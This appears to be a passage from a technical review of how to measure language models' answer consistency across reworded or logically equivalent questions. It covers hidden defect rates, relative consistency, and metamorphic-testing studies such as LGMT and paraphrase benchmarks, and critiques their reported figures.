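Question 4 has three right answers out of five, so the chance that two different wordings drawn at random both get right answers is 30%. Raising the share of right answers to the power $k$, the number of wordings drawn, gives $0.6^2 = 36\%$ instead, because this shortcut also counts draws in which the same wording comes up twice. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the shortcut overestimates reliability on average.

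They also warn against averaging over tasks before taking the power. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its average is 35%. Taking the fifth power of that average suggests it would succeed five times in a row on only 0.5% of tasks. Taking the fifth power for each group of tasks and then averaging gives 8.2%, nearly all of it from the easier quarter.

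The binomial formula is undefined if any group has fewer than $k$ results, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) points out. A tester must then choose a $k$ no larger than the smallest group or drop the small groups, which changes the mix of questions. Repeated attempts at the same task are interchangeable, but different wordings may not be. A question with a contraposed premise may be much harder than one with a swapped synonym, so two studies with the same $k$ are comparable only if they also reword questions in similar ways.

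### The limits that accuracy sets

Consistency also depends on accuracy, even with a single variant. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the source questions and $b$ the accuracy on the variants. The model cannot get both questions right more often than it gets either one right, so consistent accuracy is at most the smaller of $a$ and $b$. For the lower limit, count the errors. A share $1-a$ of the groups has a wrong source answer and a share $1-b$ has a wrong variant answer. Even if these errors never fall in the same group, they spoil only $(1-a)+(1-b)$ of the groups, and the remaining $a+b-1$ have two right answers. So

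$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \frac{K}{N}\ \le\ \min(a, b).$$

Subtracting this from $a$ gives the range of the hidden defect rate:

$$\max(0,\ a-b)\ \le\ \frac{L}{N}\ \le\ \min(a,\ 1-b).$$

If answering the source question correctly doesn't change the probability of answering the variant correctly, the two events are *independent*. Consistent accuracy is then $ab$, and the hidden defect rate is $a(1-b)$.

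A model that scores 80% on both the source questions and their variants can have a hidden defect rate anywhere from 0% to 20%. If its errors on the two fall in the same groups, it gets both questions right in 80% of the groups and has no hidden defects. If they fall in entirely different groups, it gets both right in only 60%, and its hidden defect rate is 20%. If the errors are independent, it gets both right in 64%, and its hidden defect rate is 16%.

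| Accuracy on source and variant | Both right: lowest | Both right: independent | Both right: highest | Hidden defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% | 0% to 20% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.25% | 95% | 0% to 5% |

When accuracy is high, a model with independent errors is almost as inconsistent as its accuracy allows. A model that scores 95% on both wordings has a hidden defect rate of 4.75% if its errors are independent, and the highest rate possible at that accuracy is 5%. The possible range is wider with more wordings. A model that scores 95% on each of six wordings can get all six right on anywhere from 70% to 95% of questions, and independent errors would give 73.5%.

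The invented model with 100 test groups in the previous section scored 80% on the source questions and 78% on the variants. It got both right in 62% of the groups, close to the 62.4% expected if the two results were independent. A correct source answer was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the model would get the variant right. It got 77.5% of the variants right when its source answer was right and 80% when its source answer was wrong.

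By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's consistent accuracy was 56.84%, higher than it would be if its static and variant results were independent. Its static accuracy was 73.34%, and the other published rates imply that its accuracy on the variants was at most 67.1%, so independence would give a consistent accuracy of at most 49.2%.

A model can do better than independence predicts without recognising equivalent questions, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model always gets half of a benchmark's questions right in any wording. On the other half, it gets each wording right 60% of the time, independently of its answers to other wordings. Its accuracy is 80% on both source questions and variants. It gets both right in $0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 36\% = 68\%$ of the groups, which is 4 points more than the 64% that independence predicts from its overall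 accuracy.

### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a score that compares a model's consistency with what chance would produce at the same accuracy. They designed it for contrast sets, groups of slightly edited questions whose right answers may differ. The calculation uses only which of the model's answers are correct, so it also works for equivalent variants.

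Take $n$ pairs of questions, and suppose the model gets $t$ of the $2n$ answers right. Johnson and Marasović imagine scattering those $t$ right answers over the $2n$ questions in every possible way, with each way equally likely. The number of ways that leave exactly $c$ pairs fully right is

$$m(c,t) = \binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{t-2c}\,2^{\,t-2c}.$$

The first factor chooses the $c$ pairs that are fully right. The next chooses which of the other pairs contain one right answer, and the power of 2 covers which of the two questions in each such pair it is. Dividing by the total number of arrangements, $\binom{2n}{t}$, gives the probability of $c$. *Relative consistency* is the probability of getting the observed number of fully right pairs or fewer:

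$$RC(c,t) = \sum_{c' \le c} \frac{m(c',t)}{\binom{2n}{t}}.$$

If a model answers eight of ten questions correctly, and the questions form five pairs, its two errors can be arranged in 45 ways. In 5 of these, both errors fall in the same pair, which leaves four pairs fully right. In the other 40, they fall in different pairs, which leaves three. A model with four fully right pairs therefore has a relative consistency of 100%. A model with three has $40/45$, or 89%, although three is the lowest number possible with eight right answers. The score is too generous on very small tests because ties count in the model's favour.

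On larger tests the chance results lie close together, and a difference of a few pairs can move the score a long way. Johnson and Marasović compare two imaginary models on 100 pairs:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Pairs fully right | 45 | 55 |
| Average expected by chance | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |

Model 2 gets more pairs fully right, but model 1 has the higher relative consistency. Model 1 gets about three more pairs fully right than expected by chance, while model 2 gets about one fewer than expected. Johnson and Marasović would still choose model 2 for practical use. They see relative consistency as a way to compare how well training methods encourage consistent answers and not just accurate ones.

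They found a similar contrast in published results. A program that parses sentence grammar got 17.3% of pairs fully right, and a reading-comprehension model got 17.6%. The parser's accuracy was 55.3%, so chance alone would have given it about 31% of pairs, and its relative consistency was near zero. The reading model's accuracy was only 40.1%, so chance would have given it about 16%, and its relative consistency was 97.8%.

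The calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue in practice. Differences in difficulty can strongly affect the score. On the benchmark with an easy half, which has 100 pairs, the model gives 160 right answers and gets 68 pairs fully right. Its relative consistency is 99.7%, but all of its advantage over chance comes from the mix of easy and hard questions.

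The method also combines the two accuracies into one total. If a model scores 90% on the source questions and 70% on the variants, the formula gives their average, 80%, as the maximum share of pairs that can be fully right. The true maximum is 70%, because a pair is fully right only if its variant is answered correctly. A model that reaches this maximum is as consistent as its two accuracies allow, but still has a hidden defect rate of 20%.

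Repeating an answer also raises a model's relative consistency on equivalent variants, even when the answer is wrong, because the model gets both questions right or both wrong. On a changed variant, repeating the old answer lowers relative consistency, because an answer that was right for the source question is now wrong. Johnson and Marasović's results fit this pattern. They tested eight versions of UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model from 2022, on questions paired with paraphrases and with two kinds of edit that can change the answer. All eight had a relative consistency of 100% on the paraphrases, but between 10% and 99% on the edits.

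One of those eight versions got 66.3% of the answers right and 58.2% of the paraphrase pairs fully right. In another 16.3% of the pairs, it got exactly one question right. Its relative consistency is 100% because randomly scattering its correct answers would almost never do as well. A model with the same accuracy and no split pairs would also score 100%, but it would get 66.3% of the pairs fully right.

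Johnson and Marasović mention the simpler alternative of placing the observed consistency on a scale from its lowest to its highest possible value. This version of UnifiedQA-v2 would score 76% on that scale, which leaves room to show improvement. They prefer relative consistency because it is a probability, so a reader can see whether a model is above or below chance.

Another approach, in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), is to plot consistency against accuracy and add curves for the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording instead of from differences between questions. For pairs with the same accuracy $A$ on both wordings, this share is

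$$\frac{\text{share of pairs with exactly one right answer}}{2A(1-A)}.$$

This measure is 0% if the model never splits a pair and 100% if its answers are independent. It is about 37% for the same version of UnifiedQA-v2. For the model on the benchmark with an easy half, it is 75%, so unlike relative consistency, it still shows that the model's answers often depend on the wording.

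## Experiments with variants derived from formal logic

Rewording a test question can accidentally change its correct answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the premise "My car has four wheels" and the conclusion "I own a car". If "car" in the premise is replaced with the broader word "vehicle", the conclusion no longer follows, and a model is correct to change its answer from True to Unknown. They designed Logic-Grounded Metamorphic Testing (LGMT) to prevent such accidents by rewriting formulas instead of sentences.

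### From English to a formula and back

LGMT starts from benchmarks that state each question twice, once in English and once in *first-order logic*. This formal language has symbols for "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$), "if ... then" ($\to$), "for all" ($\forall$) and "there is" ($\exists$). It also has *constants*, which name particular things, and *predicates*, which name properties and relations. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples has the premises "All social media applications have chat features or video features" and "TikTok is a social media application". The conclusion is "TikTok has chat features or video features". With $S$ for "is a social media application", $C$ and $V$ for the two features and $t$ for TikTok, the premises are

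$$\forall x\,(S(x) \to (C(x) \lor V(x))), \qquad S(t),$$

and the conclusion is $C(t) \lor V(t)$.

A program then applies one law of logic. "If P, then Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q", so the program can rewrite the first premise as

$$\forall x\,(\neg S(x) \lor C(x) \lor V(x)).$$

A language model translates the new formula into English, with instructions not to simplify or reason about it. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the new premise is that every application either isn't a social media application or has at least one of the two features. Statements the program did not change keep their original wording. The model under test answers the source question and the variant separately, and the software compares the two labels. In one case with a similar premise, a model correctly answered Unknown to the source question but wrongly answered No to the variant.

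The laws guarantee that the old and new formulas are equivalent, but the model is given only English text. The source question uses the benchmark's own English, while the variant uses a machine-generated translation of the new formula. The two can differ in meaning if the translation is wrong or if the benchmark's formula did not match its English.

### Twenty ways to rewrite a question

LGMT has 20 metamorphic relations in four groups. All of them require the two answers to be the same.

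| Group | Relations | What the program changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10 | The logical form of a statement | "If P, then Q" becomes "not P, or Q" |
| Symbol | 2 | The name of a thing or a property, wherever it occurs | "All social media applications ..." becomes "All objects with property P ..." |
| Premise | 5 | The order, number or grouping of the premises | "TikTok is a social media application" appears twice |
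| Conclusion | 3 | The conclusion, by an addition that makes no logical difference | "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one" |

The formula group includes De Morgan's laws and reordering statements joined by "and" or "or". The premise group can also shuffle the premises, add an irrelevant one, join two with "and", or split one in two. The other conclusion relations use "and" to join the conclusion to a true statement, or put two negations in front of it.

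Zhou and colleagues prove that six of the ten formula relations are *complete* in a limited sense: a program can use them to rewrite any first-order formula into *prenex negation normal form*. In this form, every "for all" and "there is" comes at the front, no "if" remains, and "not" applies only to simple statements such as $S(x)$.

The proof assigns each formula a list of six numbers, including how many "ifs" it contains and how many "nots" are in the wrong place. It compares lists in dictionary order, so the first number that differs decides which list is lower. Every rewrite of a formula lowers its list. The list cannot keep getting lower forever, so the rewriting must stop, and it stops only when the formula is in normal form.

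The six rules do not connect every pair of equivalent statements. For example, "P" and "P and P" are equivalent, but both are already in normal form, so none of the six rules turns one into the other. Zhou and colleagues say they are not claiming completeness in the usual logical sense, and they put the rule for removing repetition among the other four formula relations.

Their theorem also says that each formula has only one normal form, apart from the names of its variables. That is true only if the program follows their fixed order of steps. Take "everyone is happy, and someone is tall", or $\forall x\,H(x) \land \exists y\,T(y)$. Depending on which symbol the program moves to the front first, the result is

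$$\forall x\,\exists y\,(H(x) \land T(y)) \quad\text{or}\quad \exists y\,\forall x\,(H(x) \land T(y)).$$

Both are in normal form, and none of the six rules turns one into the other. This gap does not affect the experiment, because the proof concerns long chains of rewrites and the experiment applies only one relation to each question.

### The experiment and its main results

The source questions came from three benchmarks: 995 from FOLIO, 4,245 from LogicNLI and 1,000 from ProverQA. LogicNLI and ProverQA are largely machine-generated. Applying the 20 relations gave 76,298 possible test groups. Running them all would have cost too much, so Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 200 groups per relation, for a total of 3,091. One of the formula relations did not apply to any of the questions, so the results cover 19 relations.

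Zhou and colleagues report in their paper on the software that FOLIO supplied 2,673 of the sampled groups, or 86%, while LogicNLI supplied only 93, despite providing two-thirds of the source questions. Many groups therefore share a source question. The team chose the sample size to keep the margin of error below 5 percentage points for each of the four kinds of relation, but that calculation assumes the groups are independent, so the true margins may be wider.

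They tested six models with four styles of prompt: zero-shot or few-shot, each with and without chain-of-thought. These are the results from May 2026 for zero-shot chain-of-thought, their default, with the conditional hidden defect rate added:

| Model | Static accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Hidden defect rate | Conditional hidden defect rate | Violation rate | Consistent-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
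| GPT-5.2 | 73.34% | 56.84% | 16.50% | 22.5% | 26.76% | 16.40% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.53% | 60.97% | 12.56% | 17.1% | 20.84% | 18.19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.38% | 52.38% | 13.01% | 19.9% | 25.43% | 22.19% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.91% | 55.65% | 14.27% | 20.4% | 24.72% | 19.64% |
| o4-mini | 69.36% | 56.20% | 13.17% | 19.0% | 22.06% | 21.74% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.44% | 56.71% | 15.72% | 21.7% | 29.44% | 13.85% |

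Each model failed the variants of 17% to 23% of the original questions it had answered correctly. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had almost the same static accuracy, but GPT-5.2's failure rate on these variants was 22.5% and Claude's was 17.1%.

DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest violation rate, but nearly half of its violations came from groups in which its source answer was wrong. After a wrong source answer, it gave a different answer to the variant about 50% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude. Its violation rate was high partly because it repeated fewer of its mistakes, which also gave it the lowest consistent-error rate in the table.

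### Which rewrites caused the most disagreement

Zhou and colleagues also give violation rates for each group of relations.

| Group | Average over six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | 16.33% | 10.60% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 21.90% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |
| Formula | 24.81% | 21.36% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 27.86% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |
| Symbol | 33.06% | 27.75% (o4-mini) | 36.50% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |
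| Conclusion | 33.78% | 26.33% (o4-mini) | 40.17% (DeepSeek Reasoner) |

For every model, changes to the premises caused the fewest violations, and changes to symbols and conclusions caused the most. Zhou and colleagues do not publish hidden defect rates for these groups, so the violation figures include answers that changed from wrong to right.

Adding "or" and a false statement to the conclusion produced an average violation rate of 37.5%. DeepSeek Reasoner changed its answer in 53% of these groups, and o4-mini in 23.5%. GPT-5.2's violation rate was highest when "and" and a true statement were added (44%), while Llama 3.3's was highest with double negation (47.5%).

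Shuffling the premises doesn't alter any sentence, but the models changed their answers in 14.8% of those groups on average. Some of these changes may be chance variation between two runs of the same model. Renaming therefore doesn't explain all of the 33% for renamed symbols, since the models would probably have changed some of those answers after any edit.

### Does chain-of-thought prompting add hidden defects?

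Zhou and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting on its own often increases hidden defects. The hidden defect rate did rise for all six models when they added chain-of-thought to a zero-shot prompt. But static accuracy also rose for five of the six, so the conditional rate is the fairer comparison:

| Model | Hidden defect rate: without, with | Conditional rate: without, with | Change in conditional rate |
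|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.46%, 16.50% | 22.4%, 22.5% | +0.1 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 11.88%, 12.56% | 16.2%, 17.1% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.58%, 13.01% | 17.2%, 19.9% | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12.10%, 14.27% | 17.7%, 20.4% | +2.7 |
| o4-mini | 12.78%, 13.17% | 18.8%, 19.0% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 11.87%, 15.72% | 19.2%, 21.7% | +2.5 |

The increase almost disappears for GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, but most or all of it remains for Llama 3.3, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner. If the groups were independent, chance could easily produce differences of up to about 2.4 points, so even these three increases are only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

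The rise in DeepSeek Reasoner's hidden defects could also come from the questions it newly got right with chain-of-thought, which were probably harder than the rest. Chain-of-thought raised its static accuracy from 61.76% to 72.44%. If the model remained as reliable as before on variants of the questions it already got right, failing on variants of 36% of the new ones would account for the whole rise.

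That explanation fits the other two models less well. Llama 3.3 got fewer source questions right with chain-of-thought. DeepSeek Chat's static accuracy rose by 1.55 points, but its hidden defects rose by 2.17 points. Newly correct answers could explain this only if many other answers also changed between the two prompts.

Hidden defects can also increase while overall results improve. GPT-5.2's consistent accuracy rose from 53.61% to 56.84% with chain-of-thought, and DeepSeek Reasoner's rose from 49.89% to 56.71%. Both models answered more source questions correctly and lost only some of those additional correct answers on the variants. Consistent accuracy fell slightly for Claude and DeepSeek Chat, and by 3.3 points for Llama 3.3.

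The few-shot prompts allow a second comparison of conditional rates:

| Model | Few-shot | Few-shot with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 17.4% | 19.2% |
| o4-mini | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 19.7% | 14.7% |

With examples in the prompt, chain-of-thought lowered the conditional rate for four models and raised it for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek Chat. These are the only two models whose rate rose by more than a point in both comparisons, so the claim fits them fairly well but does not hold for all six.

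The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, reason under every prompt, so their figures measure the effect of the instruction to reason step by step, not the effect of reasoning itself.

### Surface patterns or strange wording?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the models approximate logic by matching patterns in the wording. They reason that renaming the properties or rephrasing the conclusion would not affect a model that followed only the logical structure. They also cite the rise in hidden defects under chain-of-thought, but the conditional rates weaken this evidence.

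However, the variants differ from the source questions in more than names or phrasing. After renaming, a premise may contain a phrase such as "x bears relation Pre3 to labeledData", so the model has to keep track of arbitrary codes in sentences that hardly resemble English. A model that reasons soundly about ordinary sentences could make mistakes here, as a person might, even if it didn't rely on pattern matching to answer the original question.

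One of the formula relations suggests that the translation affects the models' answers. It only renames a variable, for example from $x$ to $y$, which makes no difference in normal English because a sentence like "everyone is happy" has no variable in it. Yet the models changed their answers in 35.6% of these groups, though this figure is imprecise because there were only 22 groups. The new variable name is unlikely to have caused the changes, and the machine's rewording of the sentence is a more likely cause.

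The additions to the conclusion have a different problem. In the formula, the program adds the logical constant "False", which is false by definition. In the English version, this becomes "five times five equals one", which is false because of arithmetic, and the premises don't cover arithmetic. If the premises rule out that TikTok has either feature, the right answer to the source question is False. But a model that uses only the premises could reasonably answer Unknown to the variant, because the premises don't rule out that five times five equals one. Adding "and" with a true arithmetic statement can turn True into Unknown in the same way.

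Errors in the benchmark's formulas may also cause some of the violations. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 FOLIO entries by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5%. When they ran a solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from FOLIO's label 18% of the time, although Han and colleagues, who made FOLIO, had checked the labels with an inference engine. If LGMT translates a wrong formula into English, the variant can have a different right answer from the source question. Renaming a predicate can require translating almost every premise, while shuffling the premises requires no translation, so formula errors would help explain why renaming caused more violations.

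Zhou and colleagues attributed only five of the 360 violations in their audit to translation or misread output, but they checked the variants against the formulas, not the original English. In two of the failures they print as examples, the model's changed answer is right for the text it was given. One variant has lost the information that a model was trained with an algorithm, and the other has one "not" where its formula should have two.

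A tester could separate the effect of the logical rewriting from that of the translation by translating the original formula back into English unchanged and asking the question again. If the model changed its answer nearly as often as it does on the variants, the translation would be the cause of most of the violations. Zhou and colleagues report no such test. Their results show that the models' answers depend on the wording, but not that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

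### Later tests based on logic

As of December 2026, no logic-based test covers the strongest publicly available models. When Zhou and colleagues released the software in October, they reported results for the same six models. The newest OpenAI model in the later tests is GPT-5.4.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, avoid one weakness of LGMT. They generate both the source question and the variant from formulas and use the same procedure to turn them into English, so a mismatch between a human-written sentence and its formula cannot explain a changed answer. They rewrote the rules in each question with De Morgan's laws, double negation, and the law that turns "if P, then Q" into "not P, or Q", choosing a law at random for each step of reasoning. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B changed between 21.1% and 37.5%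 of their answers, about 20 percentage points more than when the team asked the original questions again.

Liu and colleagues argue that the variants' greater difficulty is not the main cause, because if it were, far more answers should go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For o3, the two shares were 12.5% and 10.8%. But this comparison is between two sets of rewritten questions, which are probably about equally hard. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 points from the original questions to the mixed rewrites, so losses far exceeded gains there, and difficulty may have played a large part. Explaining the laws in the prompt made little difference. Accuracy on the rewritten questions rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

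For GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off, Gu and Chen's figures imply a hidden defect rate of 26% to 28% on contraposed questions. The exact value depends on how many of the four source questions the model got wrong have a contraposed variant. High reasoning effort raised the model's consistency on pairs of source and contraposed questions from 72.4% to 94.5%. With reasoning still off, prompting the model to think step by step raised the share of questions it got right in all five versions, one of which reverses the answer, only from 60.3% to 61.7%.

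The full-size GPT-5.4 got 86.6% of questions right in every version, both with reasoning off and at high effort. High effort raised its score on stacked negations from 50% to 94% but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. At high effort, the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in the "all" and "some" category, including on 24 of the 50 source questions. An ordinary accuracy test would find those 24 errors, so they are not hidden defects.

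Gu and Chen describe their score for each kind of rewrite as the share of pairs with both answers right. That share cannot be higher than static accuracy, but GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 95.4% on double negation with a static accuracy of 92.9%. The score is consistent with counting all pairs whose answers match, right or wrong. The range given above for GPT-5.4-mini is the same under either definition.

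Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, used a solver to find edits that change a question's logic but not its answer. For example, they might change "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "to the left" if the puzzle still gives the same answer. These variants are not logically equivalent to the source questions, but the results show the same cancelling of gains and losses. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2% on their FOLIO questions before the edits and 82.1% after one edit, although 16% of its answers to the edited questions went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

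*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that more reasoning can remove hidden defects. Each question stated who was in front of whom in a line of people, then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. To create a variant, Jiang and Zhai replaced some statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the statements. They tested GPT-5.4 on 1,800 pairs of original and variant questions, with lines of 4 to 1,024 people.

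For yes-or-no questions, the hidden defect rate can be calculated from the published figures. As before, $L$ is the number of lost answers and $G$ the number gained. The violation rate is $(L+G)/N$ and the fall in accuracy from source to variant is $(L-G)/N$, so half their sum is $L/N$.

| Reasoning effort | Static accuracy | Accuracy on variants | Same answer to both | Hidden defect rate | Conditional rate |
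|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A model can solve the task from a single statement, without working through the whole line, because the person at the front is never behind anyone. With 2,048 people in line, high effort no longer prevented the failures. GPT-5.4 got 94% of the source questions right but only 65% of the variants, which implies a hidden defect rate of 31%. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the questions at that length, so the number of people may not be the only cause.

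They also tested made-up words, which is relevant to LGMT's renamed predicates. Qwen3.5-27B still answered 87.1% of the questions correctly when invented words served as comparatives like "taller" or "older". When invented words stood for directions, accuracy on the variants was only 54.6%, close to guessing, even though the prompt explained which words were opposites. The effect of unfamiliar names therefore depends on the kind of word they replace.

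## Experiments with reworded questions

When people repeat a question, they usually change the wording or the order of a sentence, or make a typing error. They rarely contrapose a premise. Tests with these everyday edits are therefore closer to ordinary use than tests with rewritten formulas, but no law of logic guarantees that the right answer stays the same, so testers have to check the variants themselves or have another model do it.

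### Thirty-six kinds of edit

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest test of this sort. They implemented 36 of the 191 metamorphic relations in their catalogue and tried them on GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the open model Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence follows from another, rated how positive a text is, and named the relation between two people or things in a text. For each of these four tasks, the team sampled 1,000 inputs from a labelled benchmark. Simple programs made edits such as typing errors, and Hermes 2 made harder ones such as paraphrases. The experiments produced about 560,000 test groups across the three models.

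The models violated the relation in 18% of the groups. GPT-4 did so in 14%, Llama in 18% and Hermes 2 in 21%. The differences between relations were much larger, as a selection shows:

| Edit | What the relation requires | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain two entailments together | The answer is not "contradiction" | 0% |
| Change the capital letters | Same answer | 10% |
| Paraphrase the text | Same answer | 17% |
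| Replace words with synonyms | Same answer | 19% |
| Misspell words | Same answer | 20% |
| Replace words with antonyms | Different answer | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different answer | 39% |
| Swap the two sides of a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80% |

Much of this range comes from how strict each relation is. If A entails B and B entails C, A must entail C, but the test required only that the model not label A and C contradictory. Two of the three labels therefore passed, and the violation rate rounded to 0%.

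The relation with the 80% rate is far stricter. If X is the parent of Y, for example, the model has to answer "child" when the tester swaps X and Y. The models answered in their own words, and software checked whether the second answer was the opposite of the first. Across all the relations in this task, the software marked only about 13% of the source answers as right. Cho and colleagues think this is because a pair can have several correct relations, but the test accepts only one. David Bowie, for instance, is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". The 80% rate is therefore weak evidence that the models contradicted themselves.

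Results are cleaner when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, because the model picks one of three labels and the software only has to compare them. The models got about 72% of the source questions right, then violated the relation in about 18% of the groups where the source answer was correct. When the source answer was wrong, the relation still held about four times in five, so the test missed those errors. For wrong answers to questions about a passage, the relation held seven times in eight.

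When Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand, they attributed only 62% to the model, so the violation rates overstate how often the models were at fault.

### Checked paraphrases on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues used only paraphrases but filtered them more strictly. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question by following a randomly chosen tip, such as reordering the clauses, or by using a set tone, such as formal or casual. A program removed any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. The team kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that the two questions had the same meaning and a second, smaller model found that each entailed the other. They then tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the remaining paraphrases.

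Average accuracy over all the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference was 7.3 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B on the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. Individual answers changed more often. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, had the highest mismatch and conflict rates. Its original answer received a different grade from the majority of its answers (a mismatch) on 23.3% of the MATH-500 questions. Its answers to paraphrases of the same question received different grades (a conflict) on 47.6% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

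On the mathematics benchmarks, a mismatch always means that the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the factual benchmarks, it can also mean that the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, but the published rates imply that about half of those mismatches were switches between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

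The results for GPT-4.1 are more informative about capable models:

| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy | 37.4% | 73.7% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answers lost in the majority vote | 11.3% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Right answers whose paraphrases conflict | 33.9% | 22.7% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Any-correct rate | 49.2% | 85.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
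| All-correct rate | 25.0% | 58.5% | 70.0% | 84.6% |

The majority vote hides most of the failures on GSM8K. GPT-4.1 lost only 1.9% of its right answers by that measure. But for 25.9% of the questions it had answered correctly, it got some paraphrases right and others wrong, so each of those questions has a hidden defect.

The share of right answers lost in the majority vote varied widely between models. On GSM8K it ranged from 1.9% for GPT-4.1 to 16.0% for Qwen3 0.6B, and on MATH-500 from 3.6% for GPT-4.1-mini to 26.2% for Llama 3 8B. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o lost 31.9%, nearly three times as much as GPT-4.1.

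Faghih and colleagues published two inconsistent sets of all-correct rates for the mathematics benchmarks. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one table has 70.0% and another 87.2%. The higher figure is incompatible with their other results. On average, 5.3% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question received the less common grade. This share can be at most half for any question, so at least 10.6% of the questions must have received both grades. Since the any-correct rate is 96.5%, the all-correct rate can be at most about 86%. The conflict rates are also inconsistent. For Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, the detailed tables imply a rate of 65%, not 47.6%.

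Paraphrases that accidentally changed the problem probably explain part of the instability on GSM8K. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy there, though their static accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%. If the models' own weaknesses caused the whole loss, the strongest models should have lost much less than the weakest. Faulty paraphrases, however, lower a strong model's accuracy at least as much as a weak one's.

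### Does one right answer show that a model knows?

Faghih and colleagues interpret the any-correct rate as a measure of what a model knows but cannot always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess on an open-ended question is so unlikely that a single right answer shows the model knows it. GPT-4o answered 56.6% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in the original wording and 72.2% in at least one wording. On this view, it knew the answers to about 16% more of the questions than its score on the original wording showed.

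The argument is strongest for questions with thousands of possible answers. Many questions have only a few plausible answers, and each extra paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess correctly. Adding paraphrases can raise the any-correct rate but never lower it, so a model's apparent knowledge would depend on how many paraphrases the tester used.

To use the hidden knowledge, the team also had seven models write their own paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven gave more right answers, but most of those six also declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%. GPT-4o gave fewer right answers than before, but it attempted fewer questions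 and got a larger share of those right. For most of the models, the method seems to have increased the willingness to answer more than it recovered knowledge.

### Size and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and more consistent, and reasoning improved both measures. For the 32-billion-parameter model, turning reasoning on lowered the mismatch rate from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. Reasoning also made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models less consistent on SimpleQA. Working through a problem at length can correct an arithmetic mistake but may not help a model recall an obscure fact.

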